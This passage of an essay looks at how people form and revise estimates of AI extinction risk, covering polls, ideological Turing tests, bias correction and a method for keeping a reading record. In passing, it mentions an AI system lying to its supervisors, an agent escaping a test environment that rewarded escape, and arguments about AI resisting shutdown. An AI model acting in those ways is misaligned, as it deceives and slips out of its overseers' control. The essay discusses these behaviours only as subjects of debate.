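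When the argument appeared with counterarguments underneath, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. If rises and falls had been equally likely, a split this uneven would occur in about one in 80 polls. In the main poll, which did not include the counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer.

The average estimate in the main poll rose by "about 1.3%". AI Impacts does not specify whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the starting figure, but the change is small either way. The average across the polls was 24%, so a rise of 1.3 points would take it to 25.3%, and a proportional rise to 24.3%.

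Adding a few lines of counterargument seems to have turned a slight rise in estimates into a fall. But AI Impacts compared different rounds of polling rather than randomly assigning who saw the counterarguments. A commenter suggested also adding a reply to each counterargument. If estimates then rose again, people might be responding to whatever they read last. If they stayed about level, the earlier fall may have come from people seeing that an objection existed without knowing whether it had an answer.

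The answers were also very noisy. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Respondents found it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates. One person rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. People who answered with a slider moved more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

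The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although people use it very often to justify concern about AI. A commenter pointed out that it gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. A respondent who started at 24% might well find that reassuring. The same sentence could raise Owen's estimate from 1% and lower Judith's from nearly 50%, so neither of them can use the change in their own estimate to tell whether a text is alarming for other people.

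Field tried a similar test on the experts whose familiarity with safety concepts he had measured. Each was randomly assigned one of four readings:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell that summarises worries about alignment
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies
- *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI in the near future
- a news article from *WIRED* about preventing misuse of AI, which served as a baseline because it mentions neither AGI nor extinction

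Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, including that catastrophic risks are overstated. They became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance. The alarming passages were not clearly more persuasive than the *WIRED* article, although the experts rated Russell's excerpt most favourably.

Only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reading was also meant to take less than five minutes. Some respondents raised objections they probably already had. One objected to naive extrapolation, saying that the same reasoning about computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than any atom.

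Field takes the small shifts as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews. If much of their scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature, as Field also suggests, one passage was far too little to make up for it.

### Irrelevant or too late?

There are two main explanations for why people who already know the subject shift only slightly. One is that lack of exposure never caused the disagreement. On this view, Judith and Owen would still be far apart if each had read everything, because they weigh the same arguments differently. The other is that exposure came too late, because years of selected reading may have shaped which arguments each of them trusts, and a few weeks of reading the other side can't undo that. Experiments could help distinguish the two explanations, but nobody has yet run them on AI risk.

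| Experiment | If exposure was not the cause | If exposure came too late |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers read both sides, in a random order | They end up in the same place whichever side they read first | The side they read first keeps an advantage |
| Committed people read the other side for years instead of weeks | They still barely move | Their shifts add up |
| Concerned and sceptical people judge a different debate in which theory has run ahead of evidence | They split in a similar way | Their views depend on what they have read about that debate |

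The 2023 project fits the first explanation better. Its participants could state most of the opposing case and still disagreed, seemingly because they differed in how far they trusted long theoretical arguments. Some of the dispute may also be over questions that more reading wouldn't resolve. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disagreements about AI risk by whether the disputed premise is definitional, factual, causal or moral. Reading can supply a missing fact, but it is less likely to settle what should count as a catastrophe.

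Past experience can shape how a person weighs arguments, though. Owen has spent six years watching designs that looked sound fail in practice, while Judith's philosophy degree trained her to follow an argument to its conclusion. If those experiences taught them what to trust, selection caused part of their disagreement, even though neither is now missing a particular text. The project's results are evidence against missing arguments as the cause, but they don't rule out selection altogether.

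Evidence from other subjects suggests that exposure to the other side can still change long-held views. Fox viewers who habitually watched 14 hours a week still learned from CNN and moderated their attitudes. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which chatbot conversations tailored to each person's own reasons durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But both cases involved factual claims about past events, while claims about what would follow the creation of machines more capable than people can't yet be checked.

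On AI risk itself, newcomers at the Harvard talk changed their views more than self-described experts did. We would expect this if early exposure matters most, but also if newcomers simply hadn't thought about the question yet, so the result doesn't favour either explanation by much.

Karger and colleagues offer a different explanation for why the 2022 tournament changed so few minds. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely because nobody could check their forecasts for 2100 soon enough to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. If they are right, the same arguments should move people more on questions that will be answered soon.

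Scholars who test their disagreements with new research report more changes in belief. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of participants in such projects said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was more complicated. Several described learning when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. The participants who disagreed about AI risk could produce forecasts and arguments, but they couldn't run experiments to test their predictions about 2100.

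The way the institute chose its participants also made large shifts less likely. The sceptics qualified because they had put the risk below 1% in a tournament that exposed them to the opposing case for four months. Anyone the tournament had persuaded would probably have been ineligible. Like the believers who reach the end of Trammell's ten steps, they were the people left after others had changed course. So their steadiness is a poor guide to how much reading the other side would move Owen, whose team has never discussed the subject.

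These results also bear on the earlier corrections, which gave every unread item a fixed strength. The 22 participants spent weeks giving each other such items, yet at the median their odds changed by about a quarter at most. Either the missing arguments were much weaker for them than in the example, or the participants gave those arguments too little weight. Judith can't tell in advance which would be true of her, so she shouldn't treat a small shift after reading Gyges's list as proof that her original estimate was right.

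## What does passing an ideological Turing test show?

If Gyges's list barely changes Judith's estimate, she may have found the arguments weak, or she may have misunderstood them. She could check her understanding by writing as a sceptic and asking real sceptics whether they believe she is one. This exercise is called an ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation.

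### Caplan's challenge to Krugman

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test on the blog Econlib (2011). The economist Paul Krugman had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think because they listen, but that conservatives can't explain liberal views at all. Caplan, a libertarian, suspected the reverse was true among academics, and pointed out that both claims could be tested.

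Caplan suggested putting himself in a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on which one wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same with five libertarians and an audience of libertarian readers. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more people than Krugman would. The blogger Leah Libresco recalls in *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* (2013) that Krugman didn't accept.

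Most later versions use written answers instead of live questioning. An organiser sets questions and collects answers from people who hold a view and from people imitating them. Judges who hold the view read the anonymised answers and mark each as real or fake. An imitator passes if the judges accept their answer about as often as they accept genuine ones.

### Christians who made better atheists

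Libresco ran her own test in 2011, when she was an atheist. Her fifteen participants answered four questions about atheism as atheists and four about Christianity as Christians, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. So nearly everyone answered honestly in one round and pretended in the other. The averages below come from the results for each entry on Patheos, which hosted Libresco's blog, and from its *Christian Round Winners* (2012). They exclude one participant who identified as both an atheist and a Christian.

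| Round | Judges | Average share convinced by real believers | Average share convinced by imitators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheist | 1,133 atheists | 56% | 62% |
| Christian | 93 Christians | 59% | 49% |

In the atheist round, the three entries that convinced the most atheists were all by Christians, and they convinced 94%, 87% and 80%. Libresco was the most convincing real atheist, with 71%, while another real atheist convinced only 36%. Writing as a Christian, Libresco convinced 78% of the judges, more than any real Christian did. One real Christian convinced only 30%.

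Libresco found that judges had relied on poor clues. One Catholic did well posing as an atheist because many judges thought no Christian could enjoy a particular webcomic. Caplan, who also voted, reported on Econlib that he took mentions of obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist, and a focus on the problem of evil (why God would allow suffering) as a sign of a fake. He wasn't more than 80% sure about any answer.

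Libresco also blamed her questions, which were so dull that Christians could easily guess what an atheist would say. The next year she asked stranger questions and got more varied answers, and some of the atheists accused each other of being fakes. But in the 2013 test, two Catholics again did better than all five real atheists, according to Patheos' *Atheist Round Winners* (2013).

### Vegetarians, Democrats and Brexit voters

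A test on LessWrong in 2015 used diet instead of religion. Its 53 judges read thirteen short statements by vegetarians, meat-eaters and impostors of both kinds, and estimated the probability that each was genuine. They were right 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. On average, they gave impostors a 59% chance of being genuine and honest writers 55%. Only eight judges scored better than they would have by answering "50%" every time.

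Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a larger experiment, with data from 2019. The researchers asked 902 Americans to write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, assigning the party at random so that about half had to lie. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and earned up to $4 for telling real from fake. These readers did no better than chance, even with statements from their own party, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. The writers couldn't predict how well their own statements would do. A statistical model was right about 70% of the time, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that readers missed.

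Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people with a known position on veganism, Covid vaccines or Brexit to write three reasons that someone on each side might give. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. A reason passed an absolute test if a rater who held that view agreed or strongly agreed with it. It passed a relative test if its rating was at least as high as the average for genuine reasons, rounded to the nearest point on the scale.

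| Imitators | Passed the absolute test | Passed the relative test |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans posing as non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans posing as vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine opponents posing as supporters | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters posing as opponents | 49% | 54% |
| Leavers posing as Remainers | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers posing as Leavers | 44% | 66% |

The first row shows why a test needs genuine answers for comparison. Non-vegans gave each other's reasons an average of only 4.49 out of 7. That rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan's reason passed on the relative measure if it left a non-vegan neutral. On the absolute measure, which lacks this comparison, vegans seem not to understand non-vegans.

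Brand and colleagues made passing easier by editing the entries to put every reason into the first person and remove insults. For example, one person posing as a vaccine opponent had called vaccine opponents idiots, which would have given the writer away at once. The study therefore measured whether people knew the other side's reasons more than whether they could pass for its members.

Its most important finding for Judith and Owen is that people who said they often researched the topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass. They were less likely to pass on the absolute measure for veganism. Brand and colleagues suggest that the self-reports may be inaccurate, or much of the reading and discussion may have been one-sided. Either way, a pass is poor evidence that someone has read widely.

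### Why twenty judges are too few

Someone organising a test among acquaintances might find twenty judges. Suppose each judge sees one answer by a concerned person and one by Owen pretending to be concerned, and has to say which is fake. If all twenty guess at random, the chance that at least 15 are right is about 2% (21,700 of the 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers). It therefore seems reasonable to count Owen as caught if 15 or more judges are right.

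Now suppose that Owen's imitation is poor enough for each judge to have a 60% chance of spotting it. Twenty judges will reach 15 only about 13% of the time, so Owen will pass about seven tests in eight. Lowering the mark to 12 would catch him 60% of the time, but judges who were only guessing would reach it 25% of the time, so a quarter of perfect imitators would fail. More judges would help more:

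| Judges | Right answers needed | Chance of reaching this by guessing | Chance if each judge is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 2% | 13% |
| 100 | 61 | 2% | 46% |
| 200 | 115 | 2% | 79% |

These figures assume that the judges make independent mistakes. If they all share a false belief about webcomics, two hundred of them may do no better than one. Adding judges also makes the measure of only a single essay more precise, and Owen would have to write several to find out how well he does in general. Judges are harder to keep when they have more essays to read. Patheos' *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012) reports that Libresco gave each entry its own survey in 2012, and responses fell steeply as people got tired of reading.

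### A question about AI risk

Liron Shapira, who is concerned about AI risk, has publicly tried to argue Robin Hanson's sceptical position. His audience knew who was speaking, so they couldn't judge him blind, but the public attempt lets Hanson and his readers correct any mistakes. LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests*, a list of posts on the subject, includes the diet test and a November 2025 attempt to imitate a view of effective altruism, but none of its titles describes a blind test on AI risk.

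Libresco's experience suggests asking a question that slogans don't answer, such as "A company discovers that its most capable AI system has been lying to the people who supervise it. What should they do on Monday morning?" Owen would answer as someone concerned about AI risk and Judith as a sceptic.

| Judge | Would look for | Would suspect a fake if the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Worry about what else the system is hiding, and about whether punishing this lie would teach it to lie better | says that the system has woken up, or that it hates people |
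| Sceptical | Questions about how the test worked, what the training rewarded and whether the behaviour recurs, then ordinary fixes such as tighter permissions | says that nothing can go wrong, or that profits matter more than safety |

Owen might first write that the system "wants to be free". A concerned judge would probably reject this, because the usual worry doesn't require the system to resent anyone. A better draft might read, "I'd take it offline. If we only train away the lies we caught, we may be left with the ones we can't catch."

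Judith might give herself away by spending most of her answer criticizing the concerned side. Preposterous Universe's *The Atheism/Religion Turing Test* describes this mistake in the libertarian Ilya Somin's attempt to write as a liberal. His liberal sometimes seemed more interested in disputing libertarianism than in making a positive case for liberal views.

An honest writer can also fail. A commenter discussing Libresco's test recalled a liberal Christian whose sincere answer did badly because judges associated liberal views with atheism. The commenter worried that the best strategy for everyone, honest or not, was to describe a typical believer and add a few quirks. Similarly, an engineer who worries about AI risk for unusual reasons might score lower than Owen if Owen had learned the usual ones.

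### Passing the test or steelmanning

To pass the test, a person has to give the arguments that opponents actually make, which may not be the best ones. By contrast, steelmanning, the opposite of attacking a straw man, means answering the strongest version of an opposing argument, even if nobody in the conversation has put it that way.

Rob Bensinger, in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), accepts that steelmanning is useful but doesn't think people should do it in most arguments. He would rather they focus on learning about the subject, and he values the ability to pass an opponent's ideological Turing test more than charity or steelmanning. Zack M. Davis, in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), ranks steelmanning above passing the test.

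Suppose Judith tells Owen that a capable AI would resist being switched off because it would want to live. Owen thinks this is silly, so he looks for a stronger version. He decides she must mean that badly written software might ignore a shutdown command, which he has seen happen. He finds this more plausible, but researchers who are concerned about AI risk make a different argument, that an AI has to keep running to achieve almost any goal. Owen hasn't read that argument, so he repairs Judith's with ideas he already has. Preparing for an ideological Turing test would have led him to find out what concerned people think.

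On the other hand, if Owen learned to reproduce Judith's own version perfectly, he would understand Judith better but know no more about AI. One commenter on the dispute made a similar point about philosophy papers, saying that readers mainly want to know which conclusions are correct, and only secondarily what a rival paper's author believes. Brand and colleagues' test illustrates the problem, because they deliberately asked for reasons that opponents would agree with, whether or not the reasons were good.

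Another commenter asked how anyone could strengthen an idea without understanding it first. This suggests that readers with a lopsided information diet could use the test to find which arguments they have missed or misunderstood, then steelman those arguments before deciding how far to move their estimates.

### What Owen would learn from failing or passing

If Owen fails to pass as a concerned writer, he has probably found a gap in his information diet. He should still ask the judges what gave him away, since a real atheist, who presumably knew what he believed, convinced only 36% of other atheists. Using the wrong slang wouldn't mean he had missed anything important, but if the judges tell him that the danger doesn't depend on an AI hating people, he has found a topic to read about.

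Owen learns less from a pass, because the test covers only the arguments that come up. Suppose the case for concern has ten main arguments and Owen knows eight. If the organiser asks about four of the ten, picked at random, there is a one in three chance that neither of the two he doesn't know will come up. If the organiser asks open questions, as Libresco did, Owen can answer using only the arguments he knows. The judges won't notice a missing argument if they have never heard it either.

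Passing also doesn't show that Owen has weighed the arguments fairly. A barrister can present a client's case convincingly without believing it, and Brand and colleagues acknowledge that a test of mimicry can't reveal what the mimic believes. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, both sides could summarise most of the other's case, but their estimates stayed far apart.

Caplan made a bolder claim for the test, that a position is less likely to be right if someone can explain it correctly and still disagree, and more likely to be right if understanding it almost always leads to agreement. But the test can't supply this evidence, because people who come to understand a view and accept it can no longer take the test as imitators. Everyone who passes by posing as a writer concerned about AI risk will be someone the case for AI risk failed to persuade, however good that case is. To get the evidence,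 researchers would need to follow people from before they learned the case and count how many ended up on each side. Even then, as in Trammell's model, the people who stayed long enough to learn it would not be a random group.

Libresco's history shows how hard a single case is to interpret. She convinced more Christians that she was one of them than any other imitator did, and she later became a Catholic. Understanding Christianity may have helped to persuade her, or she may have understood it well because it already attracted her.

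A pass can also reflect what someone's surroundings forced them to learn. Caplan was confident of beating Krugman partly because his own doctoral programme had taught him Krugman's kind of economics, while Krugman would have had to study libertarianism in his spare time. Brand and colleagues looked for a similar advantage in imitation among two minorities, vegans and people who refused vaccines, and found no evidence of one.

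The exercise may still help those who do it, whatever their scores. Libresco reports that it made participants curious about what their opponents thought. She was trying to work out how the other person reasoned, which required that person's help, rather than looking for a weak point. Brand and colleagues found that people who passed judged their opponents less harshly, but the difference was often small. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) tested whether the exercise itself can reduce hostility. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, they had 203 people defend either their own side or the opposite one, in a debate or in writing.

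### A chatbot as judge

If Judith doesn't know twenty sceptics, she could ask a chatbot whether her essay sounds like a sceptic wrote it. In May 2024, the researchers who ran the experiment on Democrats and Republicans had GPT-4 judge 48 of the statements. It classified too many as sincere, even more than human readers did, including a sarcastic caricature of a Democrat.

Newer models may be less easily fooled, but they could have other weaknesses. Because a chatbot has learned what sceptics usually write, it may accept a stereotype and reject an unusual but sincere answer. It may also rate Judith's essay too generously if it can tell that she wrote it. She could check by mixing her essay with several by real sceptics and several poor imitations, then asking the chatbot to judge each one in a new conversation. If it accepts nearly all of them, its approval of hers is no evidence that she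 passed. The sceptics' essays would have to be unpublished, because the chatbot might recognise published ones from its training data.

Chatbots also make it easier to cheat. The researchers collected the political statements before ChatGPT existed, but an imitator today could have a chatbot write the whole answer and might pass without learning anything about the other side.

Judith would probably get more from a chatbot by asking which common sceptical arguments her essay leaves out. She could then look up each one in a sceptic's own words. She could also ask a real sceptic whether the list is complete, since a chatbot is likely to miss an argument that few people have published.

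## How can a reader choose opposing sources and record how each one arrived?

If Judith fails to pass as a sceptic, she learns that her information diet has gaps, but she still has to decide whose work to read next. Meanwhile, her friends and her feed will keep sending her the same kinds of sources. Knowing about the problem won't be enough, because people often fail to correct for biases they know about.

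### What a correction needs

In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke wrote that to correct a biased judgement, a person has to be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their judgement to adjust it. Judith is aware of her bias and wants to correct it. She also has a good idea of its direction, since her course assigned mostly texts about danger, but she can only guess its size.

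A warning alone has unpredictable effects. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of studies in which researchers told people about a bias in advance or drew their attention to it. Awareness removed the bias in some studies, but in others people adjusted too little, too much or not at all. For example, people with the idea of kindness in mind usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. If they realise that something arbitrary put the idea there, they often overcorrect and rate the stranger as less kind than they otherwise would. Judith could overcorrect too, by assuming that her course left out far more than it did.

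In the Econlib post, Bryan Caplan remarks that economists would be more inclined to treat this mixture of errors as evidence that people are rational. Errors in both directions may cancel out in the average of a large group, but that doesn't help Judith, who is correcting one estimate and can't tell which error she is making.

People can recognise that a source is influencing them and still fail to control its influence. *How does explicit reliability guide choices?* reports an experiment in which participants chose between colours with help from sources whose reliability they knew. Some sources were right only half the time. Participants accurately reported that these sources had influenced them, and that the influence grew when more of these sources agreed, yet their choices remained biased. The bias didn't significantly reduce their accuracy, so they may have had little reason to resist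 it.

### Warned about repetition

The psychologist Klaus Fiedler studies people who treat biased samples as if they were fair. He calls this metacognitive myopia and says in *Metacognitive Myopia* that it is most noticeable when the context makes the bias obvious.

Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, tested this with 84 people who imagined choosing a flatmate. They listened to recorded reports about four applicants. Some points came up two or three times, in slightly different words and a different voice. The researchers told half the listeners that some points would recur and not to let the repeats affect their ratings. Other people rated the applicants from descriptions without repeats.

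| Applicant | Separate points | Points including repeats | Rating without repeats | Rating with repeats | Rating with repeats and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 good, 4 bad | 5 good, 5 bad | 46 | 51 | 47 |
| B | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad | 46 | 56 | 60 |
| C | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad | 59 | 49 | 52 |
| D | 6 good, 2 bad | 6 good, 4 bad | 60 | 55 | 55 |

The ratings are averages on a scale from 0 to 100. Without repeats, people clearly preferred C and D. With repeats, B overtook C and slightly overtook D. The warning should have brought B back down to about 46, but people who heard it rated B at 60.

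In a second experiment, the repeats came from the same speaker, so they couldn't be taken as a sign that several flatmates agreed, but the bias remained. In a third, the researchers told some participants that the repeats came from a flatmate with a personal interest in the decision, but they made only superficial corrections. Fiedler and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people watched television reports about a stock-market game. On some days, two programmes reported the same winning shares. Viewers preferred the shares they had heard about most often, even when the reports repeated the same wins, and warnings didn't prevent this.

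Enke and Zimmermann's participants, by contrast, mostly stopped double counting once they had seen independent and overlapping signals side by side. They worked with numbers on a screen, while Fiedler's listeners had to remember a recording. The experiments differed in other ways too, but this difference suggests that Judith will do better by keeping a written list than by resolving to be careful.

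### A tightrope walker in the browser

A tool from 2012 kept such a list automatically. *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget* (Munson, Lee and Resnick, 2013) describes a Chrome extension that scored the political leaning of the news sites a person visited. It displayed the week's balance as a figure on a tightrope. If the person's reading was lopsided, the figure leaned and the extension suggested neutral or opposing sites.

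More than 1,100 people installed it. Some saw the figure at once, while a control group had to wait 28 days. Among about 600 people whose reading leaned left, those who saw the figure shifted slightly more towards the centre than the control group. For a typical left-leaning reader, who made about 187 visits to news sites in four weeks, the difference equalled four extra visits a month to a strongly right-leaning site, or twenty to a neutral one.

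The study's abstract gives a larger range, from one to two visits a week to opposing sites. The upper number matches the result for right-leaning readers, but there were only about 40 of them. The difference between those who saw the figure and those who didn't could easily have been due to chance. Most left-leaning readers changed very little, and a minority changed a lot. The researchers looked for personality traits, political views or other characteristics that predicted who changed, and found none.

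These volunteers had chosen to install a tool for balancing their reading, so other people might respond even less. The tool rated each site as a whole and could not detect whether two articles made the same argument. Because the figure showing readers their balance appeared together with the suggested alternatives, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Munson and colleagues suggest that information probably influences a choice most when people get it before they choose. A weekly total comes too late for that, though it can reveal a pattern the reader hadn't noticed. Judith can get some of both benefits by starting each entry in her record before she opens the text.

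### Five rows of a reading record

A useful record of reading on AI risk needs only a few fields:

- **Source:** the author, title and date.
- **Route:** the person, feed, course or search that brought it. If a friend sent it with a joke about how stupid it is, the joke belongs here too.
- **Position:** what it claims about the size of the danger. A text that only criticises a proposed ban should go down as neutral on this question.
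- **Repeat:** whether its main argument or evidence already appears in an earlier row.
- **Estimate:** the reader's probability before and after, always for the same outcome and the same date.

This is an invented week from Judith's record:

| Source | Route | Position | Repeat? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay on companies using AI to speed up AI research | Friend from the course | Serious danger | No | 47% → 50% |
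| News report that an AI agent broke out of its test environment | Feed | Serious danger | No | 50% → 55% |
| Podcast about the same breakout | Friend from the course | Serious danger | Yes, row 2 | 55% → 58% |
| Video about the same breakout | Feed | Serious danger | Yes, row 2 | 58% → 60% |
| Engineer's post on how the test had rewarded breaking out | Her own search | Doubts the danger | No | 60% → 54% |

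Judith ended the week seven points more worried than she began, but five of those points were double counting, because the podcast and the video covered an incident she had already heard about. If she had not changed her estimate after either one, and had responded to everything else as she did, she would have finished at about 49%.

The second column shows that nothing sceptical reached her until she went looking for it. That is a reason to suspect a filter, but not yet good evidence of one. If worrying and reassuring items were equally likely to arrive, four in a row would all be worrying one time in sixteen. But three of the four concern the same incident, so she has only two separate items, and two would both be worrying one time in four. She needs a few months of rows, with repeats merged and her own searches left out, before the balance means much.

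Owen's record for the same week might be empty because nobody at work sent him anything and he didn't look. An epistemic bubble would produce an empty record like this. In an echo chamber, the record might contain many opposing texts, but the second column would show that nearly all of them came from people who were making fun of them.

Some of the numbers in the last column will be noise. In the AI Impacts polls, some people changed their estimate of extinction risk after reading an argument about music, so Judith shouldn't read much into a shift of two or three points. Writing down an estimate every day could also make her views more extreme, since Brauer, Judd and Gliner's studies suggest that repeatedly stating an attitude has this effect. Judith could reduce that risk by recording an estimate only when a text contains an argument new to her.

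### Letting each side choose its texts

Judith's record covers only the texts that reach her. To find out what she is missing, she has to look outside her usual sources, and the easiest way would be to ask her friends for the best sceptical arguments. An exchange about AI Impacts' list of ten arguments for existential risk suggests that this would work badly. The list gives one to three counterarguments to each argument. One reader, who described belonging to a community devoted to promoting the case for danger, found the counterarguments consistently bad, as if nobody had been talking to good critics.

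For instance, one of the ten arguments is that AI will intensify competition and so push people into risks that none of them wants. The only counterargument on the list is that AI's effect on competition is unclear. The reader offered a much more specific one. Countries often refuse to let inspectors into their weapons laboratories for fear of spies. An AI system whose design every country could check might be able to inspect a laboratory and report treaty violations but nothing else. If so, AI would make some dangerous competitions easier to stop. This may not work, but it gives Judith more to think about than the counterargument on the list.

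A better procedure has four steps:

1. List the main positions on the question.
2. Ask people who hold each position to name the texts they would most want a doubter to read.
3. Decide how many texts to read from each list before opening any of them.
4. Draw that number from each list at random.

Four texts illustrate why the second step matters. The best known is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it to make the case for doom, so they would presumably nominate it. Their opponents Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no single text unites people in AI safety, but that this book comes closest to a canonical case. When both sides pick the same text, a reader can be fairly confident that it represents the position.

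The book doesn't represent everyone who is concerned, though. It argues that training will give AI systems alien preferences. One commenter on the essay thought this was beside the point, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences could be just as disastrous. A list with only one entry for "concerned" would leave out this commenter's view.

A sceptic might well nominate *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The paper sets out its own view that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it.

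*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is also sceptical, but it is mostly a reply to the book. Its authors work at Mechanize, an AI company, and they write that its critics say its work will destroy the world. One of their objections is to the book's comparison of AI training to evolution. Evolution shaped people only through their genes, which contain nothing that a person learns in life, so it had loose control over what people would come to want. Training adjusts every part of a neural network directly, which they argue makes the result much more predictable. Owen could learn a lot from the essay, but if he read it without the book, he would know Yudkowsky and Soares's case only from passages their opponents had chosen.

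The fourth text, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), reconstructs three sceptical arguments and concludes that all three fall short. It is the easiest of the texts to misfile, because a reader in a hurry might record it as sceptical. One of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The paper could still be right, but sceptics didn't choose it to represent their views.

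The first argument in the paper is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Even if this is true, it has no bearing on how likely extinction is, so it gives Judith no reason to change her estimate. The second is that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings, which people already have good reasons to address. The third is that there will be several checkpoints where people could refuse to build a dangerous superintelligence, refuse to give it weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get round the later checkpoints, and that people might not recognise the earlier ones or agree on what to do.

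Barnett and colleagues make a related argument that this reply doesn't fully answer. They expect a long period in which AI systems are strong enough to resist control in some situations but too weak to take over. They say Microsoft is in that position today, since nobody could easily shut it down and it couldn't conquer the world. During that period, developers could notice and fix problems, as they have with each version of ChatGPT's underlying models. A concerned reader may still doubt that fixes to weaker systems would work in stronger ones. But someone who had seen only the checkpoint version might think they had already answered the whole argument.

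Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstructions may not capture what individual critics think. They worked mainly from interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts because they found hardly any academic papers that develop the sceptical case rigorously. Judith should therefore let people nominate any kind of text, because accepting only journal articles would exclude most sceptics.

The third step, fixing the number of texts, prevents her from stopping when she likes the result. Suppose each text Owen draws is equally likely to raise or lower his estimate. If he reads nine, there is a 50% chance that more of them lower it than raise it. If he may stop early, as soon as more texts have lowered it than raised it, that chance rises to 75%, even if he reads each text fairly.

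Drawing texts at random stops a reader from picking the ones that look easiest to refute. He doesn't need a large pool. If four people who hold a position each name one text, he can number the texts and roll a die, rolling again if he gets a five or a six. He should record the route of each text he draws as "nominated", because he arranged for the texts to come from different sides.

### Is equal time a bias?

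If Owen reads two texts from each position, he treats the positions as equally deserving of his time, which can be a mistake. Someone who split their reading equally between geologists and people who believe the Earth is flat would learn very little from half of it, and might think the shape of the Earth was in dispute.

Equal time also depends on how the reader divides the positions. Suppose Owen lists three kinds of danger (AI systems that seize power, people who misuse AI to make weapons, and a gradual loss of human control) and one kind of scepticism. If he gives each equal time, three-quarters of his reading will be about danger. If he instead groups the dangers together and divides the sceptics into those who expect slow progress, obedient AI or a society that adapts, three-quarters will be sceptical. Either list would look reasonable to the person who wrote it, so Judith and Owen could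 check each other's lists before anyone nominates a text.

The objection is right that somebody has to decide which positions to include, and no formula can make that decision. One reasonable test is whether a substantial share of the people who have studied the question hold the position. The flat-earth position fails this test, but both sides on AI risk pass it, since researchers in the AI Impacts survey split almost evenly. A reader who wants to leave out a position should also do so before reading the nominated texts, and for a reason they would accept if it excluded their own position.

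Judith can spend four hours on each side and still conclude that one has much better arguments. But dividing her time equally from now on won't make up for an imbalance in her past reading. If she has already read 32 texts about danger and 8 sceptical ones, ten more divided equally would make it 37 to 13. To reach equal numbers, she would have to read 24 sceptical texts in a row, and many would probably repeat each other. She would do better to give more time to whichever side has more arguments that are new to her.

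### Estimating the arguments that have not arrived

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch more. If a third of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

The same reasoning can give a rough count of arguments. Suppose Judith asks two sceptics who have never met to write down every argument they know against an AI catastrophe. One lists 20 and the other lists 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The first person's list includes a third of the second person's arguments, so it probably includes about a third of all the arguments there are. That suggests a total of 60:

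total ≈ 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

Between them, the lists contain 30 different arguments, so about 30 more would be missing from both. The estimate depends heavily on the overlap:

| Arguments on both lists | Estimated total | Different arguments listed | Estimated number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 32 | 68 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 7 | 43 | 28 | 15 |
| 12 | 25 | 23 | 2 |

Even if the true total were 60, an overlap of 3 or 7 could easily result from luck or from disagreement about what counts as the same argument. AI Impacts warns that its ten arguments often rely on the same evidence or lead to the same scenario, and that people might differ on which ones are equivalent.

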